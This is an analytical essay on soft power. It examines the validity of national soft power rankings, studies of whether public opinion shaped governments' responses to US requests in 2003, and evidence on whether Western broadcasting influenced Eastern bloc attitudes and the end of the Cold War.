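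So three sets of school test results make up over 60% of a country's educational soft power. The arithmetic is correct, but the method weights statistics by how well they separate one country from another, without considering foreigners' opinions. A statistic can vary greatly between countries without making any of them more attractive. Cevik and Padilha acknowledge that, whatever the method, "weights are essentially value judgments".

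Their index put South Korea first in 2021, which allows another check on validity, since different measures of the same thing ought to agree:

| | McClory, 2019 | Cevik and Padilha, 2021 | Brand Finance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 19th | 1st | 11th |
| China | 27th | 4th | 2nd |
| Japan | 8th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Germany | 3rd | 3rd | 5th |

The three rankings agree about Germany. Their different dates explain some of the disagreement about the other countries, but do not fully explain why China is 23 places higher in the 2021 ranking than in the 2019 one. A researcher testing whether Chinese soft power wins votes at the United Nations could reach opposite conclusions depending on which ranking they used.

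### Who makes the rankings

Both rankings are produced by consultancies that work for governments. Portland has government clients, and McClory has advised senior officials on four continents. Brand Finance advises governments on how to improve their "nation brands" and uses the 2026 report to advertise custom studies, which a client can use to "publicise strong results". In the acknowledgements, the company thanks the British Foreign Office, the Polish foreign ministry and the United Arab Emirates' media office for helping to complete and promote the study.

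None of this shows that any government has bought a higher ranking, and Brand Finance describes its analysis as independent and unbiased. The firm's commercial interest probably affects its advice more than its scores. When the United Kingdom fell to fourth, for example, the firm blamed "sustained underinvestment in the nation brand", a problem it sells help with. A yearly ranking also gives clients a reason to come back, even if a country's appeal hardly changes in twelve months.

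### Do the scores predict what governments do?

Cevik and Padilha tested their index against an economic outcome, not a political one. They asked whether countries with more soft power had steadier exchange rates, after allowing for inflation, trade and other economic causes. The overall score had no statistically significant effect. The p-value was 0.22, so a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in five if none existed. Two of the six categories, culture and global reach, did have significant effects, but Cevik and Padilha acknowledge that no theory links soft power to exchange rates, and testing six categories makes a chance finding more likely.

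The closest thing to a ranking that predicts political decisions comes from *Soft Power Today*, a study the British Council commissioned from J.P. Singh and Stuart MacDonald at the University of Edinburgh. Using data from 2000 to 2012, they found that a country's "cultural ranking" had a larger effect on voting in the UN General Assembly than any other factor in their models, including the size of its economy. The result is convenient for the British Council, whose job is to promote British culture abroad. It is also a correlation. Countries with famous cultures are often rich democracies with many allies, and these vote together for reasons unrelated to culture. In *Trends in Soft Power 2020-2025*, a later study for the British Council, MacDonald and Murray (2026) warn that soft power outcomes have many interacting causes and urge caution in attributing an outcome to any particular one.

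Goldsmith and Horiuchi also found an effect on General Assembly votes, but a small one, and they used foreign opinion of American foreign policy instead of an index score.

It is still an assumption that a government with a higher score on the Soft Power 30 or the Global Soft Power Index gets more of what it asks for. A simple correlation between the Global Soft Power Index and UN votes would not settle the question, because nearly a third of the score consists of people's beliefs about which countries are influential. If a country that gets its way at the United Nations becomes known as influential, its score will rise because of the votes. The overall score also doesn't vary with the request, so the United States had 74.9 points in 2026 whether it wanted a military base from Poland or a climate concession from Brazil.

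## American requests for troops, treaties and votes in 2003

In 2003 the Bush administration asked governments around the world for three unrelated things: troops for Iraq, agreements not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and votes in the UN General Assembly. The year is unusually useful for studying soft power because each public's general opinion of American foreign policy was the same for all three requests, so researchers can test whether that opinion influenced governments more on some requests than on others.

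Goldsmith and Horiuchi tested whether public opinion affected governments' decisions on the three American requests in 58 countries, and found a large effect on one of them. This link is the end of their six-step chain. The study did not test whether Washington can improve opinion in the first place, for example through visits by its leaders.

### The three requests

Goldsmith and Horiuchi counted a country as helping in Iraq if it had sent troops there by the end of 2003, and 22 of the 58 countries had.

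The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, and its founding treaty came into force in July 2002. Article 98 of that treaty bars the court from asking a country to hand over a suspect if doing so would break certain agreements the country has with other states. President Bush, who did not want the United States to join the court, used this clause to negotiate agreements in which other governments promised not to surrender Americans without American consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Criminal Court (ICC)*, the court has never said whether these agreements override its own requests. Twelve of the 58 countries had such an agreement in force by the end of 2003.

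In a yearly report to Congress, the State Department lists the UN votes it considers important to the United States. The 2003 list had 15, on matters such as the embargo against Cuba, Palestinian refugees, human cloning and human rights in Iran. Goldsmith and Horiuchi had data for 14 and calculated how often each country voted with the United States.

### How opinion went with the answers

Gallup International had asked people in these countries whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on their own country. Goldsmith and Horiuchi subtracted the share who said "negative" from the share who said "positive", and averaged the results of up to three polls taken between June 2002 and May 2003. The scores ranged from −0.56 in France and Vietnam to 0.79 in Albania. In line with their theory, they preferred this question to one about liking America in general.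 They also avoided questions about the particular requests, because soft power is supposed to help with many issues at once.

The table compares the 29 countries with the worst opinion of American policy to the other 29. It then shows what Goldsmith and Horiuchi's statistical model predicts when opinion rises from one standard deviation below the average (−0.41) to one above it (0.12).

| | Lower half | Upper half | Model, opinion at −0.41 | Model, opinion at 0.12 |
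|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Court agreement in force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Votes cast with the US | 52% | 51% | 47.5% | 55.8% |

The model adjusts for 11 other factors that might explain a government's answer. They include whether it already had troops in Afghanistan, whether it belonged to the court or to NATO, how similar its alliances were to America's, its trade with the United States, and the military and economic aid it received. The rest are the country's wealth, its level of democracy, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was in Western Europe.

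The adjustment matters most for the UN votes, where the simple comparison shows no link between public opinion and support for the United States. The Philippines voted with the United States only a quarter of the time, although Filipinos thought well of American policy. France did so two-thirds of the time, even though the French thought very badly of it. Rich democracies tended to vote with Washington whatever their citizens thought. When countries of similar wealth and alliances are compared, those with a better opinion of American policy voted with the United States slightly more often, by about one extra vote in 14.

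### How much weight can 64.1% bear?

The study's most striking figure, the rise from 0.2% to 64.1%, is also its least reliable. It comes from a probit model, which calculates a score for each country and converts it to a probability using an S-shaped curve. With opinion as the only factor, the score for sending troops is −0.06 + 1.90 × opinion. An opinion of −0.41 gives a score of −0.84 and a probability of about 20%, while an opinion of 0.12 gives a score of 0.17 and a probability of about 57%. These probabilities are close to the shares in the simple comparison.

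Adding the 11 controls raises the multiplier on opinion from 1.90 to 10.26 and widens the gap between the predicted probabilities, from 20% and 57% to 0.2% and 64.1%. Part of this change may be real, because controlling for differences in wealth and alliances can reveal a relationship they had obscured. But the model estimates 12 effects from 22 countries that sent troops, far fewer than the roughly ten such cases per effect that a common rule of thumb recommends. Models with so few cases per effect tend to fit the quirks of their data and give extreme estimates.

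The 64.1% also describes a hypothetical country with average values on every control. Because 19 of the 58 countries had troops in Afghanistan, the average for that control is about a third, a value no real country could have. The choice of starting point matters because the curve is steep, so the size of the effect depends a lot on it. The simple comparison of 21% with 55% is probably a better guide to how closely opinion and troop commitments were related, although it doesn't account for countries' interests.

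### Salience as the explanation

Goldsmith and Horiuchi expected the troop decision to show the largest effect because it was the most salient of the three issues. To check that the issues differed in salience, they counted articles in major newspapers and business publications outside the United States from May to December 2003. They found about ten times as many articles a month on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly. Their search terms were strict for Iraq and loose for the other two, so the true gap was probably larger.

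Salience is a sensible explanation, but with only three issues it is hard to separate from everything else that differed between them. Sending troops risks lives, while most UN votes are symbolic. On the court, Washington applied considerable hard power, including threats to cut military aid, which may have reduced the influence of public opinion. If salience explained the results, the effect should also be larger for the court than for the General Assembly votes, because the press covered the court more. The model's effect is instead 4.8 percentage points for the court and 8.3 for the votes. The comparison is loose, since one figure is the chance of a yes-or-no decision and the other is a share of votes, but it does not support the salience explanation.

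The pattern has another possible explanation. In 2002 and early 2003, a question about the effect of American foreign policy was largely a question about Iraq. President Bush had named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, before the earliest of the three polls. If people answered with the coming war in mind, their answers would predict decisions about the war better than decisions about a court. The finding would then show that governments listened to their voters about Iraq, but not that a country's general appeal brings it help.

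Comparing several countries on one issue avoids some of these problems. Costa Rica's public had a favourable view of American policy (0.17), but a Costa Rican had just become a judge at the court, and the public had celebrated. A former diplomat said that the president could not risk another uproar, and Costa Rica had no agreement in force. In Botswana, by contrast, newspapers, opposition parties and campaign groups objected, but the government signed an agreement anyway. Salience therefore seems to matter within a single issue. But in Costa Rica it made people's opinion of the court more influential, and their favourable view of American policy did not help Washington.

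### Two studies that found little

Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein had reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism* (2005). They compared a 2002 Pew Research Center poll with a US Senate list of the 49 countries in the "Coalition of the Willing" that backed the invasion of Iraq. Among 31 democracies, a median of 72% of people viewed the United States favourably in countries that joined, compared with 63% in countries that did not. They thought this gap was small, especially since governments' quarrels with Washington can turn their publics against America, which would produce some gap even if opinion had no influence on policy.

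The gap was much wider among the nine non-democracies, with medians of 74% and 30%. Keohane and Katzenstein set this result aside because such countries have no established way for the public to affect policy. Their reasoning is fair, but it also suggests caution about the result for the democracies, because a strong correlation can appear where the proposed cause could hardly have worked.

Judith Kelley, a political scientist at Duke University, studied the International Criminal Court agreements in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007). The United States had made the same request to almost every state within a short time, and governments had not expected it when they decided whether to join the court. Kelley found that the rule of law best explained which governments refused. None of the 27 court members with a strong rule of law signed, compared with 21 of the 44 members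 where it was weak. She concludes that American power and threats of military sanctions explain some of the signatures. But many governments that refused spoke of the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law stressed that they had to keep their commitments.

For Keohane and Katzenstein's chapter, Kelley also checked whether opinion of the United States made a difference. Among the court's members, 73.4% of people in the seven countries that signed had a favourable view of the United States, against 62.2% in those that did not. This difference is consistent with soft power, but the signers were also less democratic. In a test of all 36 states with data, opinion had no statistically significant effect. Keohane and Katzenstein conclude from this that its influence was negligible, which goes too far, because a test of 36 states could easily miss a modest effect.

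Keohane and Katzenstein also found that cooperation continued in areas where one might expect resentment to have stopped it. NATO took command of the peacekeeping force in Afghanistan in August 2003, six months after the largest anti-war demonstrations ever held, and Germany, which had refused to fight in Iraq, was one of the main contributors. In 2004 France, Germany and Russia joined other creditors in cancelling about 80% of Iraq's debt to them. Experts on trade and development told Keohane and Katzenstein that anti-American feeling was not an important factor in those areas.

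### Why the results differ

Goldsmith and Horiuchi attribute the disagreement to the coalition list. Joining the coalition could mean sending a division or only lending a name, and the list included Turkey even though its parliament had refused the American request. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but not much. Their own data show that two of Keohane and Katzenstein's 11 democratic members, Turkey and Japan, had no troops in Iraq by the end of 2003. Counting those two as non-members widens the gap in median favourability only from about nine points to about eleven.

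The choice of poll question probably matters more. In 2002 most people in 28 of the 31 democracies had a favourable view of the United States, so Keohane and Katzenstein had few hostile publics to compare with friendly ones. But people can like a country and still object to what it is doing. Canada, Japan and Bulgaria all stood at 72% favourable, yet on Gallup International's question about American foreign policy Japan scored −0.36, Canada −0.29 and Bulgaria −0.12. Of the three, only Bulgaria had sent troops by the end of 2003. Three countries are too few to show that opinion of American policy affected these decisions, and South Korea, which also scored −0.36, did send troops.

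Kelley studied which members of the court would go back on their commitment to it, while Goldsmith and Horiuchi looked at any country, member or not, with a court agreement in force. Goldsmith and Horiuchi did not control for the rule of law, which was the best predictor Kelley found. Weak domestic courts could therefore explain part of the small effect of opinion on court agreements that the two found.

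Keohane and Katzenstein insist that opposing an American policy is not anti-Americanism, and they looked for the effects of a general dislike of the United States. Goldsmith and Horiuchi deliberately measured opinion of American policy instead. This difference makes their findings easier to reconcile. General goodwill towards the United States made little visible difference to governments, but anger about a particular policy did matter when voters were paying attention, as they were to Iraq but not to Iraqi debt.

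### Did opinion cause the decisions?

Leaders can shape opinion as well as follow it. A prime minister who has privately decided to join a war has reason to praise the United States before announcing the decision, and the resulting goodwill would look like its cause. German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder ran for re-election in 2002 as a peace candidate. Over 70% of Germans already agreed with him about Iraq, but his weeks of campaigning on it were unlikely to improve their view of American policy.

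To reduce the chance that government decisions had shaped public opinion, rather than the reverse, Goldsmith and Horiuchi dropped the poll of April and May 2003, which was taken after Britain, Australia and Poland had sent troops to the invasion. With only the two earlier polls, the effects on troops and UN votes were smaller but still statistically significant, and the effect on court agreements was not significant. The troop deployments could not have influenced these earlier polls, but leaders who had made up their minds by the autumn of 2002 could still have done so.

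Goldsmith and Horiuchi also used instrumental variables, which affect the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instruments were answers to Pew's 2002 questions about whether people had a favourable view of the United States and of Americans. They used these answers to predict each country's opinion of American foreign policy, then tested whether the predicted opinion explained the government's decisions. The effect on troops remained, but the effects on treaties and votes did not.

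Only 25 countries had both kinds of data, so Goldsmith and Horiuchi are cautious about the result. The larger problem is the assumption that liking America can affect a decision only through opinion of its foreign policy. A country that fears its neighbours may like the United States and also send troops to Iraq because its government wants American protection. A statistical check found no conflict between the two instruments, but it could not have detected this flaw because both came from the same poll and would share it.

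In November 2002 NATO invited five countries in the sample to join: Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. All five were in the half of the sample with the better opinion of American policy, and all five sent troops. The controls include NATO membership in 2002 but not invitations to join. Without these five countries, the share of the upper half that sent troops falls from 55% to 46%, compared with 21% in the lower half. A sizeable gap remains, but interests account for part of the original one.

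Another check extended the analysis to 189 countries by estimating the missing opinion scores statistically. The effects remained, but 131 of the 189 scores were estimates, so the check adds little evidence about what people in those 131 countries thought.

Keohane and Katzenstein point out that governments often don't ask when they expect a refusal, a problem that no poll can fix. Some observers told them that Washington had become more reluctant to make general requests after most of its allies rejected its pleas over the treaty banning land mines. Unpopularity would then reduce the number of requests Washington made. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's data do not record which countries were asked for troops, so Vietnam and Canada both count as having sent none, although Canada seriously considered it.

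All of this evidence also comes from a single, very unusual year. Goldsmith and Horiuchi decline to generalise from it, and say that opinion may have consequences only when people are arguing intensely about an issue. They found just two earlier studies that tested the question on large data sets, both from 2009. One, by Monti Datta, dealt with American influence at the United Nations. The British Council's later work on UN voting covers more years, but uses a cultural ranking instead of opinion. A better test of decisions about war would follow the same countries over time, including their decisions to leave Iraq, which began in February 2004. Goldsmith and Horiuchi point out that this would require polling many countries at least once a year.

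### The votes in Ankara and Sofia

The leaders of Turkey and Bulgaria wanted to help the United States. Bulgaria's leaders hoped for American support in joining NATO. Turkey's leaders expected $26 billion in American financial support and wanted a say in the future of northern Iraq, where they feared the Kurds would seek independence. Washington had also agreed to let Turkey send troops there, possibly as many as 40,000.

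In February 2003 the Bulgarian parliament approved participation in the Iraq war by 165 votes to 0, with 48 Socialists abstaining. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour of letting American troops use the country as a base for the invasion, but 19 deputies abstained. The motion needed a majority of everyone present, so it failed by three votes.

American policy appealed to about as many Turks as Bulgarians. In the 2002 poll, 15% of Bulgarians and 14% of Turks thought it had a positive effect on their country. But 66% of Turks thought the effect was negative, compared with 28% of Bulgarians, and most Bulgarians had no view. Bulgarian protests were small, while Turkish deputies received hundreds of text messages a day telling them to vote against the war. Bulgaria's government was free to act because few people were angry enough to stop it. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's score,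 which subtracts negative answers from positive ones, cannot distinguish a public with little anger from one that admires the United States.

The margin in Ankara was three votes, so public anger very probably changed the result, but several other things could have too. Keohane and Katzenstein mention splits in the governing party, the army's failure to back the motion openly, sympathy with fellow Muslims and the fear of a Kurdish state. They add that nobody can separate dislike of the United States from opposition to the war, which polls put at 90% to 95% of Turks. Much of the dislike was new. The share of Turks with a favourable view of the United States fell from 30% in 2002 to 12% in 2003, and was back at 30% by March 2004.

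In October 2003, the government of Turkey's new prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, got parliament to authorise sending soldiers to Iraq. A strong majority of Turks still opposed this, though less intensely than in the spring. The soldiers never went, because the Iraqis turned the offer down. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's data therefore show Turkey as a country with a hostile public that sent no troops, as their theory predicts, although its parliament had voted to send them. Keohane and Katzenstein, following the Senate's list, count Turkey as a member of the coalition.

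## Western broadcasting and the collapse of the Soviet bloc

Defenders of soft power argue that Western radio, television and student exchanges helped to end communist rule. Nye calls soft power "essential in winning the Cold War". On this account, forty years of contact with the West taught people in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union to distrust their own system and to want one closer to the West's. Few people wanted to defend the East European governments by the time they fell in 1989, or the Soviet Union when it broke up two years later.

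Former broadcasters have made the most detailed case for the broadcasts' influence. A. Ross Johnson, a senior adviser to the American station Radio Free Europe, and R. Eugene Parta, who ran research on the Soviet listeners of its sister station, edited *Cold War Broadcasting* (2010), which combines studies by radio veterans and historians with documents from Soviet-bloc archives. In an earlier briefing, *Cold War International Broadcasting* (2008), they based their case on audience size, the testimony of prominent people and the money communist governments spent on countermeasures.

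Testimony about the stations' influence is impressive but hard to use as evidence. Václav Havel, the dissident who became president of Czechoslovakia, called the American stations' influence "great and profound". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, thought Radio Free Europe was the West's most effective means of turning people against the East. According to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published Parta's work, Russian president Boris Yeltsin said after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991 that almost every family in Russia now listened to Radio Liberty. Parta estimated that about 15% or 16% of Soviet adults listened in an average week in 1989 and 1990. More people may well have tuned in during the coup, but Yeltsin was also thanking an ally and may have exaggerated.

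### The stations and their listeners

Voice of America, the US government's official station, carried news, entertainment and a good deal about the United States. Radio Free Europe broadcast to Eastern Europe and Radio Liberty to the Soviet Union. Both were meant to be the stations those countries would have had if they had been free. Émigrés ran the programmes and concentrated on events in the listeners' own countries. The CIA secretly funded both stations until 1971. Congress then funded them openly, and they were still on the air when the Trump administration moved to cut them in 2025. The BBC and West Germany's Deutsche Welle broadcast to the same countries.

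Western pollsters could not work in the Soviet Union, so Radio Liberty's researchers arranged interviews with Soviet citizens who were travelling abroad, collecting more than 50,000 between 1972 and 1990. Because travellers were not typical of the population, the researchers used a computer simulation developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project their answers on to all Soviet adults. The Hoover Institution (2007) reported that, by this method, Western stations reached about a quarter of adults in an average week from 1978 to 1990, or more than 50 million people in 1989. Voice of America had the largest audience for most of the period, at around 15%, while the BBC and Radio Liberty each had between 5% and 10%.

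A simulation can adjust for travellers' age or schooling, but not easily for whatever made the authorities willing to let them go abroad. Parta therefore compared his estimates with polls that Western media commissioned inside the Soviet Union in 1988 and 1989, with interviews of about 25,000 Jewish emigrants, and later with Soviet archives. These sources broadly agreed with his estimates, which are reliable enough to show that the audience was very large but probably too imprecise for interpreting a change of two or three points from one year to the next.

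The Soviet authorities tried to jam the broadcasts by transmitting noise or repetitive music on the same frequencies. The Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007) describes how the jamming varied with diplomatic relations. Moscow stopped jamming Voice of America and the BBC in 1963, resumed when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, stopped again in 1973 and resumed during the Polish crisis of the early 1980s. It jammed Radio Liberty continuously from the station's first day in March 1953 until November 1988. Radio Liberty's weekly audience rose from 10% in 1988 to nearly 17% in the second half of 1989.

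The Soviet Union spent considerably more on jamming Western broadcasts than the West spent on broadcasting. Johnson and Parta count this as evidence that the broadcasts had an impact, but it only shows that Soviet leaders expected them to. East Germany's leaders also feared Western broadcasts, but later changed their minds.

Large audiences establish the first two of Goldsmith and Horiuchi's six steps, that somebody sent a message and the right people received it. The evidence that broadcasts changed opinions is harder to interpret. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Western stations reported it at once, while Soviet media stayed silent for a week. Among Soviet travellers who listened to Western radio, 22% approved of the Soviet action and 47% disapproved, compared with 70% and 11% among those who did not listen. But Parta also found that political outlook strongly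 predicted who listened, with Soviet "liberals" tuning in most and "hardliners" much less, so many listeners would have been sceptical of the official story without Western radio.

### Hungary in 1956

Republicans had campaigned in 1952 on the "liberation" of Eastern Europe, and Radio Free Europe encouraged Hungarians to believe that communist rule would not last. In October 1956 students and workers in Budapest rose against the government. During the fighting, some of the station's Hungarian programmes gave tactical advice, including how to fight tanks. On 4 November, as the Soviet army moved in to crush the uprising, the station relayed a London newspaper's suggestion that Western military help might follow if the Hungarians held out. President Eisenhower did not intend to send any, because doing so might have started a war with the Soviet Union. Soviet troops killed about 2,500 Hungarians,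 and some 200,000 fled the country.

Most of the steps from message to government decision took place in Hungary. Hungarians heard the station, many trusted it, and the public mood was very clear. The government in Budapest even announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, but the Soviet Union then removed that government by force.

The radio's contribution to the uprising is uncertain. Hungarians had plenty of other reasons to rebel, and nobody can say how many fought longer because they expected American help. Johnson and Parta write that the stations sought to constrain Soviet power "without provoking suicidal revolt". They also write that the stations avoided tactical advice "after the early 1950s", but some broadcasts to Hungary gave such advice in the autumn of 1956.

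### A valley without Western television

Measuring how broadcasts affect people requires an audience that could not receive them for reasons unrelated to politics, and East Germany had one. Transmitters along the border and in West Berlin carried West German television to most of the country, but the signal did not reach the north-eastern corner or the area around Dresden in the south-east, which were too far away or lay behind hills. About a tenth of East Germans lived out of range, and the Dresden area became known as the "valley of the clueless".

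Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this accident as a natural experiment. They analyzed an East German institute's survey of 3,564 people, mostly students, apprentices and young workers, conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. Respondents put unmarked forms into a sealed urn, and the institute kept the results secret. They rated their agreement, from 1 (fully disagree) to 4 (fully agree), with statements that they felt closely attached to East Germany, that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, and that the state exercised power in ways that fitted their own views.

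People who watched West German television gave almost the same answers about the regime as people who never did. But critics of the regime may have been keener to watch, which could hide any increase in support that watching caused. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places instead of comparing viewers with non-viewers. Of the respondents who answered the question, 98% of those outside the Dresden district watched at least occasionally, against 32% of those inside it. Living within range thus turned about 66 people in every 100 into viewers.

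Suppose that attachment to East Germany averaged 0.14 points higher within range of Western television. If television was the only reason, and it affected only the 66 in 100 people who watched because they were within range, it must have raised their attachment by an average of 0.14 / 0.66, or about 0.21 points. Dividing the gap in attitudes by the gap in viewing is the simplest form of the instrumental-variable method. Goldsmith and Horiuchi applied the same idea to the Iraq coalition, but the instrument here is much better.

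Kern and Hainmueller found that West German television had made young East Germans *more* favourable to the regime. Their estimate for attachment was 0.22, and after they allowed for age, sex and parents' occupations, all three effects came to between 0.19 and 0.26. The effects are modest, about what one would see if one viewer in four or five had moved up by one answer. Kern and Hainmueller describe them as increases of 11% to 15%, but with the answers numbered from 1 to 4 they are only 7% to 9% of the average score.

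The method fails if something other than the lack of reception made people around Dresden more critical. The district resembled the others on 24 measures such as housing, crime and pollution, and it had voted much like them in 1946, before television. East Germans could hardly move house for a better signal, since the average person moved across a county border about once every 64 years. In an earlier survey from 1984, a comparison with people in Greifswald, a north-eastern town that was also mostly out of range, gave a similar result. But the main survey has only one district without reception, and the margins of error treat its many classrooms and workplaces as separate tests, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

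Kern and Hainmueller think the explanation is escapism. East Germans watched Western television mainly for entertainment, in a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Another possibility is that news of unemployment and crime put viewers off the West. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but that effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

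Applications to emigrate fit the same pattern. Applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted, so applying was a serious act. Within the Dresden district, counties without Western television reception averaged 6.03 new applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.82 in counties with at least partial reception. The comparison covers only 16 counties, and television was clearly not the main influence on emigration everywhere. In 1988 East Berlin, which had excellent reception, had the second-highest rate of the eight districts surveyed.

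The East German Communist Party came to tolerate Western television. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the party's youth squads tore down roof aerials that pointed west. By the 1980s, local officials were defending illegal satellite dishes. In the town of Weissenberg, they told the authorities that residents had become "much more content" since the dish arrived and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials may have exaggerated, since they were pleading to keep the dish. The Politburo legalised most private dishes in August 1988.

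### Did broadcasts spread the protests?

Contentment among East Germans in the winter of 1988 did not prevent the regime's collapse a year later. Broadcasts might still have contributed to the collapse by reporting protests, since people feel safer joining in when they know others are protesting. In many accounts of 1989, West German television played this role because East German media at first ignored the demonstrations.

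In *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* (2015), Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern tested whether Western television made protest more likely in East Germany. They studied 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990, drawn largely from police and secret police records. They calculated the strength of the television signal in each county and allowed for more than 20 other differences between counties. Counties with Western television were no more likely to have protests than counties without it. In a summary for the website Good Authority, they say this result leaves them wary of broad claims about the media and revolution.

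Observers on both sides of the Cold War attributed the rapid spread of the East German uprising of June 1953, the first national revolt against communist rule in Eastern Europe, to RIAS, the American station in West Berlin. In *Mass media and the diffusion of collective action in authoritarian regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018) compared municipalities with stronger and weaker RIAS signals and found no evidence that the broadcasts had spread the protests. They suspect that people heard about the protests from friends, relatives and workmates.

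If so, both studies have a problem. Someone in Dresden without Western television could telephone a cousin in Leipzig who had it. News that reaches one county by television and the next by telephone may cause protests in both, and a comparison of the two would show no effect. The design can measure the added effect of local reception, but it can miss an effect on the whole country.

Studies that follow the country over time can detect a national effect. Grdešić's *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990* found that more West German coverage of protests was associated with more protest in the first phase of the revolution. But journalists also cover a movement more when it is growing, so the growth of the protests may partly explain the coverage. Another study compared weekly East German approval surveys with the content of Western news. According to PoliSciData's *Less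 Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability*, it found that viewers disapproved of censorship when Western reports exposed it during the emigration crisis of 1989. This does not contradict Kern and Hainmueller, because people who watched Western television for the films in quiet times could still use it to find out that their government was lying in a crisis.

Meeting Westerners may have mattered more than watching them on television. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, but it kept tighter restrictions in some districts than in others. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) compares these districts and finds more protest in those that were more open to visitors. A visiting relative can answer questions and is harder to dismiss as propaganda than a newsreader.

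### Shoppers and voters

Western television changed what East Germans wanted to buy. Viewers in East Germany had seen commercials for Western goods for decades but could not buy the goods until reunification in 1990. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016) compared household spending after reunification in areas that had received West German television with spending in areas that had not. For each extra minute a day of West German television advertising for a type of product in the 1980s, households in areas with reception spent 1.5% more on it than households in areas without. Total spending and saving did not differ measurably, and by 1998 the effect on particular products had disappeared.

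The result is useful because it reflects what people bought after watching Western television. It suggests that viewers learned which Western goods to want, but not that television made them want more overall. This weakens one popular explanation of 1989, that advertisements made East Germans crave a Western standard of living. The test is indirect, though, because by the time Bursztyn and Cantoni could observe spending, everyone in the East had seen Western shops.

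Evidence that Western broadcasting had a political effect comes from Russia. Radio Liberty broadcast on shortwave, which reaches distant listeners by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Changes in that layer improve reception in some places and worsen it in others, for reasons unrelated to politics. Garcia-Arenas used NASA measurements of the ionosphere to estimate how well each Russian electoral district could receive the station before the presidential election of June 1991. Better reception raised the vote for Yeltsin and lowered support for the communists.

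In Russia's 1991 presidential election, listeners could act on their opinions directly by voting. Radio Liberty also gave them political news during a fierce national argument, whereas East Germans had mostly watched films and light entertainment on Western television. But Yeltsin won with 57% of the vote, about 40 points ahead of the runner-up, and would very probably have won without the broadcasts. The country's leaders had also already decided to allow the election.

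### Why Moscow did not send the tanks

Hungary in 1956 and East Germany in 1989 both had large audiences for Western broadcasts, widespread discontent and Soviet troops in the country. Moscow used its troops in Hungary. In October 1989, when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks, and the East German police held back too. Public opinion alone cannot explain the difference, because Hungarians had also made their views clear.

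Some scholars explain the change by economic decline. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its rivalry with the West. Its growth had slowed for years while it spent enormous sums on defence, and it took no part in the international production networks that were making Western firms more efficient. Its empire also cost more to hold each year. They add that many conservatives in the army and the party accepted the need to retrench, which suggests that people could reach that conclusion without admiring the West.

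The historian Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), also emphasises decline, especially outdated heavy industry and the end of the oil boom. But he thinks the Soviet Union of 1985 was lethargically stable and could have lasted for some time. In his account, Gorbachev set off the collapse by trying to make socialism live up to its ideals, and then by not using the force he still had. Attraction is part of this story, but Gorbachev's generation was attracted largely to the kind of humane socialism that Czechoslovak communists had attempted in 1968.

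Economic trouble makes a government more likely to retreat, but it does not ensure that the retreat will be peaceful. Governments in far poorer countries have shot protesters and stayed in power. China's leaders, whose economy had grown quickly for a decade, used the army against demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989. The personal views of Soviet leaders therefore mattered, and Western influence on these leaders is the best remaining argument for soft power.

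### Officials who had seen the West

Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) follows a generation of Soviet intellectuals who came of age after Stalin's death. They worked in Moscow's foreign policy institutes, or in Prague on an international communist journal, where they met Westerners and read material that ordinary citizens could not. Many came to think that their country belonged with Europe and had isolated itself by mistake. Several later advised Gorbachev, and English argues that their "new thinking" was a conviction formed long before the economic crisis became acute.

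Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. Soviet physicists had met Western colleagues for decades at conferences on arms control, and one of them, Yevgeny Velikhov, became an adviser to Gorbachev. When Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, Velikhov and others urged him to extend the pause. In 1986 they helped arrange for American scientists to set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site, to show that outsiders could verify a ban. Evangelista points out that outsiders find it hard to influence a centralised state, but once they persuade someone close to the leader, policy can change very quickly, with little role for voters or the salience of the issue.

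The Soviet test moratorium is the clearest case of persuasion influencing a government decision, but it is hard to say whose soft power it was. American scientists did much of the persuading, while the Reagan administration opposed a test ban and went on testing. If soft power means that a country gets what it wants, the moratorium was hardly an American success.

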